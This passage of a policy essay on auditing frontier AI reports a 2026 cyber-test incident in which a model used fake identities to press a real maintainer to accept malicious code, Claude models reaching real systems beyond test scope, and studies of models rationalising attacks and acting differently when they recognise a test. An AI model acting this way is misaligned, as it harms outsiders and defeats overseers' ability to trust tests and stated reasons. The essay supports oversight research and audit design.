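Some problems also take a long time to appear. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend, before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The think tank argues that testing before deployment is necessary but should not be the main means of control. A regulator can therefore refuse to treat a short test as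 evidence of how a model will behave over weeks of unsupervised work.

### The July 2026 incident

While comparing two cyber ranges in July 2026, AISI ran seven models through them a total of 122 times. The models had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

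In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, apparently as a roundabout way to solve its challenge. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code, but he refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

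Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. A mistake in some of the task instructions implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed the agents towards illegitimate ones. That doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also relied on general network security and had no monitoring designed to follow the test itself.

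Other organisations have made such mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the set of transcripts containing the fourth only while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator that was to review the incidents. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

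AISI published its account a week after the discovery and arranged for METR to review the incident. It has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. In October, AISI (2026) stated the underlying principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

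Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. But the Zero Energy runs had no internet access, and both Astra models still succeeded. When a test needs the web, the evaluator can supply a stored copy of the relevant pages or allow access to a short list of approved sites.

Governments could go further and hold their own testers to the standard they set for developers. Before testing a model with its safeguards off, the evaluator would write a short safety case claiming that nothing the model does can affect anyone outside the test, and someone from another organisation would look for reasons to doubt that claim. In July, a reviewer might have asked what would happen if a model used its internet access for something other than downloading tools. Each review would take a few days, and evaluators could reuse most of the argument in later tests.

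### When a model recognises the test

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October 2026. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the behaviour concerning and acknowledges that the company's model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

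During the incident, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

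They interpret this as a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than any other model in that comparison, and the invalid reasons always supported the same conclusion. For a regulator, this means that a model's answers about what it would do are poor evidence of how it will act. Monitoring that relies on a model's stated reasons has the same weakness, because the model may give a plausible excuse for a bad action. Anthropic had reached a similar view after earlier incidents of its own.

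The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in 1 per cent or less. One of them, GPT-5.5, never delivered an attack, mainly because it foresaw or met practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

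The newest Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training. That caution seems right, because both explanations predict the same test results and differ only in how the model would behave outside tests.

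A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that writes that its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent figure hard to interpret. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in such a test as important evidence, partly because some models have written that they were in a simulation during real use. Mythos 5 made the same mistake about a real maintainer.

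Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test. Suppose that a model behaves well in 300 runs but writes in 270 of them that it is probably being evaluated. Only 30 runs remain as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The bound may need to be higher still, since a model can recognise a test without writing so. Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, and compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described tests for misalignment as still nascent. For now, a regulator should give a clean result from such a test much less weight than one from a test of ability.

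## What outside auditors can check

An outside auditor could check whether a developer's staff followed its own safety policy and who would be able to steal the model's weights. A government evaluator cannot learn these things from test scores, and it usually has a model for a few weeks and learns little about the company that developed it. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an auditor by the end of 2026, but they have said little about what the auditors will examine. People also use the word "audit" for several jobs that need different skills.

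### Four jobs with one name

| Job | Access needed | Skills needed | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, preferably without refusals and with its full reasoning | Elicitation, and knowledge of the field tested | Whether the company acts on the results |
| Checking that the developer followed its own policy | Internal records, approvals and staff | Auditing, with enough machine learning to follow the records | Whether the policy is strict enough |
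| Reviewing a safety case or risk report | The full document, the evidence behind it and the people who wrote it | Safety engineering, statistics and AI research | Whether the developer left out unfavourable evidence |
| Inspecting security | Networks, buildings and staff accounts | Cyber security | What customers can do with the model |

Private testers face the same difficulties as government ones, including models that recognise a test. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models also behave differently on the same task depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised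 the person, but newer ones no longer do, so a tester may not notice the effect. Auditors should therefore run some of their tests under the identities of ordinary customers.

An auditor checks compliance by comparing what the company did with what its policy requires. Suppose the policy says a safety officer must approve every change to a deployed model, and the company made 2,000 changes last year. If the auditor picks 60 at random and finds an approval for each, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent lacked one. That is good evidence of what the company usually does, but if staff skipped approval only for the one change that made the model dangerous, her sample had just a 3 per cent chance of including it. She would do better to also examine every change that affected a safeguard, though she would need enough technical knowledge to recognise those changes.

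A developer can also comply fully with a bad policy. It might promise to run a set of biology questions on every model, and keep doing so long after the questions have become too easy to measure anything. A reviewer of the developer's safety case could object, because her job is to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. So could a reviewer of its risk report, which explains how dangerous the developer thinks its models are and why. But both reviewers depend on the developer for the evidence. If the report describes 50 failed attempts at a task and omits a 51st that succeeded, a reviewer will find out only by opening the raw logs.

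Security inspectors look for ways to steal or tamper with the model. Their work supports the other three jobs, since most safeguards are useless once a thief has the weights. However, a well-guarded model can still be dangerous when customers use it.

Auditors check different things, so one can easily miss a problem that another would find quickly. Suppose a developer's policy requires new tests whenever it retrains a model, and an engineer skips them. A tester who received the earlier version will correctly report that it is weak. A reviewer will find those scores in the safety case and accept them unless she asks which version they came from. An auditor who compares the dates of the training runs with the dates of the tests would catch the omission. But if the policy had never required new tests, that auditor would have no breach to report, and only the reviewer would have grounds to object.

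Auditors cannot do any of this work from documents alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can explain in five minutes which documents matter, and may mention a problem that nobody wrote down.

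### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

The most detailed plan for combining these jobs is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information, so attacking a public chatbot without that access does not count as auditing.

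Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A regulator concerned mainly with catastrophe might not want scarce specialists to spend much time on social effects.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a developer could pass every test of its public models while a more capable model that no outsider has seen writes code on its internal network.

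Audits vary greatly in depth, so the proposal grades them by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditors do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
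| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful to a regulator mostly because they show what an audit cannot establish. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. A developer that hid a model or a set of bad results could therefore pass the best audit available today. Until better methods exist, the law has to help deter and expose such deception, for instance by making it a crime to mislead an auditor and by protecting employees who report it.

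Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat it as void once those assumptions fail. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, hold extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor things that change daily. Commercial practice is moving in this direction. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from an American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. That is frequent by accountancy standards, but if a developer updated its model every month, customers would be using an untested version about two-thirds of the time.

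Developers will resist giving outsiders this much access. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read its most secret documents on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might analyse material too sensitive even for that and give the auditors only a summary, although they would then have to trust the system.

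A government could encourage audits without passing a licensing law. The proposal suggests that public bodies require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially for health and defence, and decide which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. It also recommends legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, so that a developer cannot sue them for probing its systems. These measures would affect only developers that want government customers or insurance, or at least do not object to being examined.

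### Private auditors or government testers

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of this work. Governments would still have important jobs, such as giving final approval to the standards auditors apply. But relying entirely on governments would mean trusting them to have the expertise, staff and speed to keep up with developers. The earlier staffing figures support that worry, since an agency as small as CAISI could not spend months inside each company reading records and interviewing engineers.

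Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that might be paid to carry out audits, including Apollo Research, Transluce and the safety-testing company UL Solutions. This is a reason to examine the case for direct government testing carefully, though it does not make them wrong about governments.

The case for government testing is strongest when a test depends on classified knowledge, which officials can use but most private testers cannot see. A government could give security clearances to a few outside auditors, but it would then be choosing them and controlling what they could publish, so they would lose much of the independence that made them attractive.

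Authority is another advantage of government, but a limited one. Developers usually give outsiders access through individual contracts today, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A company cannot dismiss a public inspector in the same way, but AISI, although a government body, has no right of access either. The advantage depends on a legal right to enter and ask questions, which the law can also give to people who are not civil servants. The European AI Office, for example, has the power to appoint independent experts.

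The third argument for government testing is accountability. Voters can remove a minister who ignored a warning, and a court can review an unlawful decision, while a private auditor answers mainly to whoever hired it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. After an accident, for instance, a developer could point to a clean audit of something trivial. But public bodies are accountable only if people can see what they do, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

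Governments also need some ability of their own to judge what developers tell them. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes the argument that frontier labs have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". If a company says its new model is so dangerous that everyone should slow down, officials should be able to check that too.

Government evaluators should test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, such as biological weapons and attacks by hostile states, and repeat any test that a release decision depends on. Private auditors are better placed to check compliance and security, because this work takes a long time, needs little secret intelligence and resembles what commercial firms already do. Either could help review the safety case, but the regulator must still read the case's argument, which the ministry's team failed to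 do properly for the Nimrod.

Two of the bills before Congress would give the testing to independent verification organisations. If either passes, the government will still need enough testers to notice when a verifier has missed something.

### What outside reviewers have done

The best-known outside review of a developer's safety argument is METR's, from October 2025. Anthropic had written a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work it was given, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

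A regulator should want to know both whether the reviewer agreed with the conclusion and whether it found the argument convincing. If the regulator records only that the reviewer agreed, the developer may reuse a weak argument for a stronger model, for which the conclusion could be false. METR had also reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation. It could criticise the argument in public, but it could not have stopped the company from using the model.

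An outside review can be useful before the reviewer has written anything. For example, the fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents was discovered only because the company was gathering files for METR. Staff who prepare files for an outsider have to explain where each one came from and whether any are missing, questions they may never have asked themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more permanent arrangement. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he called on the industry to slow down and suggested placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko quotes critics who doubt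 that this distinction would work in practice. For example, a description of how a model got past the company's monitors might be both embarrassing and useful to attackers, and someone would have to decide whether the company was removing it for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulator could require the developer to respond to each finding within a fixed time, saying what it will change or why it will change nothing. The regulator could then count the findings that led to a change, which would be a better measure of an audit than the report's length.

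A developer that signs the European Commission's code of practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Outside evaluators are not required if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer started looking early and could not find anyone qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

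The second exception is understandable, because a developer cannot hire evaluators who do not exist. But it means a shortage of evaluators leads to less scrutiny instead of a later release, and a developer that offered poor terms might find no willing evaluators and so qualify for the exception. The AI Office could largely fix this by requiring developers to notify it when a search fails and then sending its own evaluators.

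### The White House accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its contents.

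Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. The third is an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

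The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he also said it was very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models". The accord, however, depends on outsiders doing so. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

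The September text contained no dates. The six companies agreed on some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan lists the dates from the White House's statement.

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
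| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, as a goal and not a firm promise | End of January 2027 |

The roadmaps should also cover cyber and biological risks, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies and the task force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Faisal points out that there are no clear penalties for missing a date, and no deadline for finishing an audit or implementing all the controls. In the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised controls that monitor models "around critical areas", but nobody has defined those areas.

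The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The company and auditor will therefore have to agree on a fee and scope without knowing what the work involves, or write a contract so general that it commits the auditor to very little. The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by the end of January. An auditor hired on 31 December would have had only a month to work by then, so most boards will probably have only the company's own account to rely on.

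Even a finished audit might be narrow, because the accord requires the auditor to assess whether the company's controls work, which is mostly the second of the four jobs in the earlier table. The accord sets no risk threshold and does not require a safety case, so the auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed even if the model posed a risk the public would reject. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to do them. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another commercial auditor shares this concern in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and asks for rules, since careful firms might otherwise lose business to careless ones.

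The accord could still be useful because it sets a public deadline for six large companies to let in an outside auditor, and journalists and legislators can ask in January whether they did. Signing auditors now may also persuade auditing firms to hire and train specialists who could carry out audits under a later law. The administration could make the promise much more useful by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of the first report, which would not require a new statute or reveal trade secrets.

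### How many organisations could do the work

Demand for AI auditors is growing faster than experience with auditing. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but there is no accepted standard for a rigorous audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

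The numbers in the following table are rough estimates. They are based on organisations that have published work on frontier models or sell audits to technology companies, with an allowance for others that are less well known.

| Job | Likely suppliers | Organisations able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a frontier model | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Irregular and similar groups | 5 to 10 |
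| Reviewing a safety case or risk report | METR and a few research groups, perhaps with safety engineers from other industries | Fewer than 5 |
| Checking compliance | Schellman and other audit firms, large accountancy firms | Dozens, if they hire AI specialists |
| Inspecting security | Commercial security companies | Dozens, but far fewer against a hostile state |
| Auditing a whole company at AAL-2 | Several of these organisations working together | Probably none alone |

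Auditors are therefore most plentiful for the work that reveals least about the model itself. A developer that wants a respectable audit by 31 December will find it easiest to hire a firm that examines records and controls. Desai acknowledges that such firms and technical evaluators have different expertise, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. For example, a large audit firm could manage the work and check the records while METR or Apollo Research tested the models.

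The number of specialists may be a tighter limit than the number of organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough audit of one developer takes 15 people six months. Auditing all six signatories once a year would then occupy the equivalent of 45 people full-time. However, the companies all have the same hiring deadline. If all six audits began in January, the audits would require 90 people at once, or more than 20 from each of the four technical groups named in the table if those groups did all the work. Auditing three companies in each half of the year would reduce the peak to 45. The companies with the most capable models should go first, since the others would have to wait until July.

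## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord can choose its own auditor and will pay for the audit. This gives the auditor a reason to please the company, even if nobody asks it to lie. If the auditor is too critical, the company can hire someone else next year, and other auditors will notice. The auditor might therefore leave a doubtful finding out of the summary, or accept an explanation that it would have questioned elsewhere.

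An auditor that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to future models. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still needs their permission to test an unreleased model.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial there with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

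From 1996, Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water emissions, and report to both the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for a false report. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

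The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private audit firm. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
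- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent of plants at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings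 as within the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, J-PAL, gives a 28 per cent reduction in "air and water pollutants", which could wrongly suggest that both clearly improved. The average reduction is also partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped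 the highest 1 per cent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

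Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had a separate effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody checked the readings, and a plant that still chose its auditor could look for one with a reputation for leniency.

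### From 473 factories to six developers

The conflict also arises outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Before the trial, Gujarat already had qualified auditors, certificates and compulsory rotation, and the auditors still falsified their reports. An AI regulator that introduced these usual safeguards but let developers choose and pay their auditors could get the same result.

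Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model or review its safety case. If four were qualified but two had conflicts of interest and one was busy, only one would be left and a random draw would be pointless. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would. They think auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

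Tests may be easier to repeat with AI than with pollution, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a developer can save an exact version of a model for another team to test. Judgements are harder to repeat, because two competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. A regulator therefore could not pay reviewers according to how closely they agree.

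The effect on pollution may be the least likely to carry over to AI. The plants that reduced their pollution risked having the regulator cut off their electricity, while those slightly above the limit faced little risk and changed little. If a government cannot act on an audit that finds problems, more honest auditors will give it better information but may not make the developer any safer.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

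A government can also let a company's own employees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing staff to do certification work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well and save the agency a great deal of work, but their employer benefits when the aircraft is approved.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, contributed to both crashes.

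In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the approval, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft model. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that two years after the second crash, the inspector general still found weak oversight of Boeing's delegated staff and too few engineering resources at the FAA.

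A harsher report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that one of the delegated employees had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed them on to the FAA. Boeing did not adequately change the design. Delegation had put an expert in the right place to notice a problem but had not ensured that the regulator heard about it.

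An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it accepted the word of the internal safety teams that the accord requires. It could let those teams handle routine checks, but its own staff should examine anything new, such as an unfamiliar safeguard or a new way of giving a model access to computers. The law should also require the teams to report serious concerns to the regulator, even if their managers disagree.

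The FAA has since shown how a regulator can take back delegated work and later return it. It took over the final checks on each finished 737 MAX in 2019, and on each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. The FAA then let Boeing resume all the checks because Boeing's findings were similar to the inspectors', as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. These checks concern whether an individual aircraft is fit to fly, not whether the design is safe. The comparison was also weaker than Gujarat's, because Boeing and the inspectors examined different aircraft and Boeing knew which weeks it would do the checks. An AI regulator could improve on it by secretly repeating some of the developer's checks on the same model.

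### An overseer for the auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling the company consulting services. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board, a private nonprofit, decides which firms may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine those firms. The law also restricted which other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

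Congress still lets listed companies choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that the overseer has to counter. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, testified in favour of compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress left it out of the law.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the civil service, but a government would approve its standards. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and test an audit's quality by giving another auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work. To make capture harder, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

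A separate institution to supervise auditors may be excessive while there are fewer than ten technical auditors, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool. A unit inside the regulator could start sooner. But a regulator that has relied on an audit to approve a model may not want to discover that the audit was poor, so the unit would need the same freedom to publish as the government's testers.

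### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

If the developer chooses from a list of approved auditors, it can find one with the right skills quickly, but auditors still compete to please it. If officials choose, they can match the auditor to the work, but they might favour friends or avoid an auditor who has embarrassed the government. A random draw prevents both kinds of favouritism, but it could send a biology specialist to examine a company's network security.

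A regulator could combine these methods by listing the qualified auditors for each part of the work, removing those with conflicts, and drawing from the rest. The developer could object to the result for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but could not name a replacement. If only one suitable auditor remained, the regulator would have to rely more on independent payment and repeat checks.

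Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, but recommend none because there is little evidence about which works best. The table compares the main options, along with the philanthropic funding that many evaluators already receive.

| Who pays | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Needs no new institution | The auditor may fear losing the client |
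| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Their losses stop at the policy limit, but the public's do not |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product works safely | They may care little about harm to outsiders |
| A levy on all developers | No developer can reward or punish its auditor through the fee | Someone has to collect the money and set the fees |
| Philanthropists | The money does not come from developers | Donors can withdraw it and may have strong views on AI |

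A levy looks best for audits that a release decision depends on, and it would not have to be large. In the earlier example, an audit took 15 people six months. At the $350,000 per person per year that IFP assumes for government specialists, each audit would cost about $2.6 million, or about $16 million a year for all six companies. Private auditors might charge two or three times as much, but developers could still afford the levy.

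Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The six companies are supposed to have signed contracts with their auditors by then, so the first contracts will probably establish the arrangement that the proposal was meant to avoid.

Other industries also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. A specialist that audited all six frontier developers for equal fees, and did no other work, would exceed either limit, because each developer would provide about 17 per cent of its income. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit. Auditors could also take on other work, though selling advice to the companies they audit would recreate the problem at Arthur Andersen.

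Rotation brings in people who have not grown used to a company's explanations, but a new team needs time to learn how the company works. If that takes two months of a six-month annual audit, changing auditors every year would use a third of all audit time, while changing every four years would use about 8 per cent. A four-year term seems reasonable, with the regulator choosing the next auditor. Only the regulator should be able to end a term early, so that the developer cannot dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding.

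### Licensing and Britain's roadmap

A licence can keep out incompetent auditors and gives competent ones something to lose. Brundage and colleagues suggest several levels of certificate, with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, which would let academics help and gain experience. If licensing starts too early, officials may test for the wrong skills or shut out small research groups that are better at the work than large firms.

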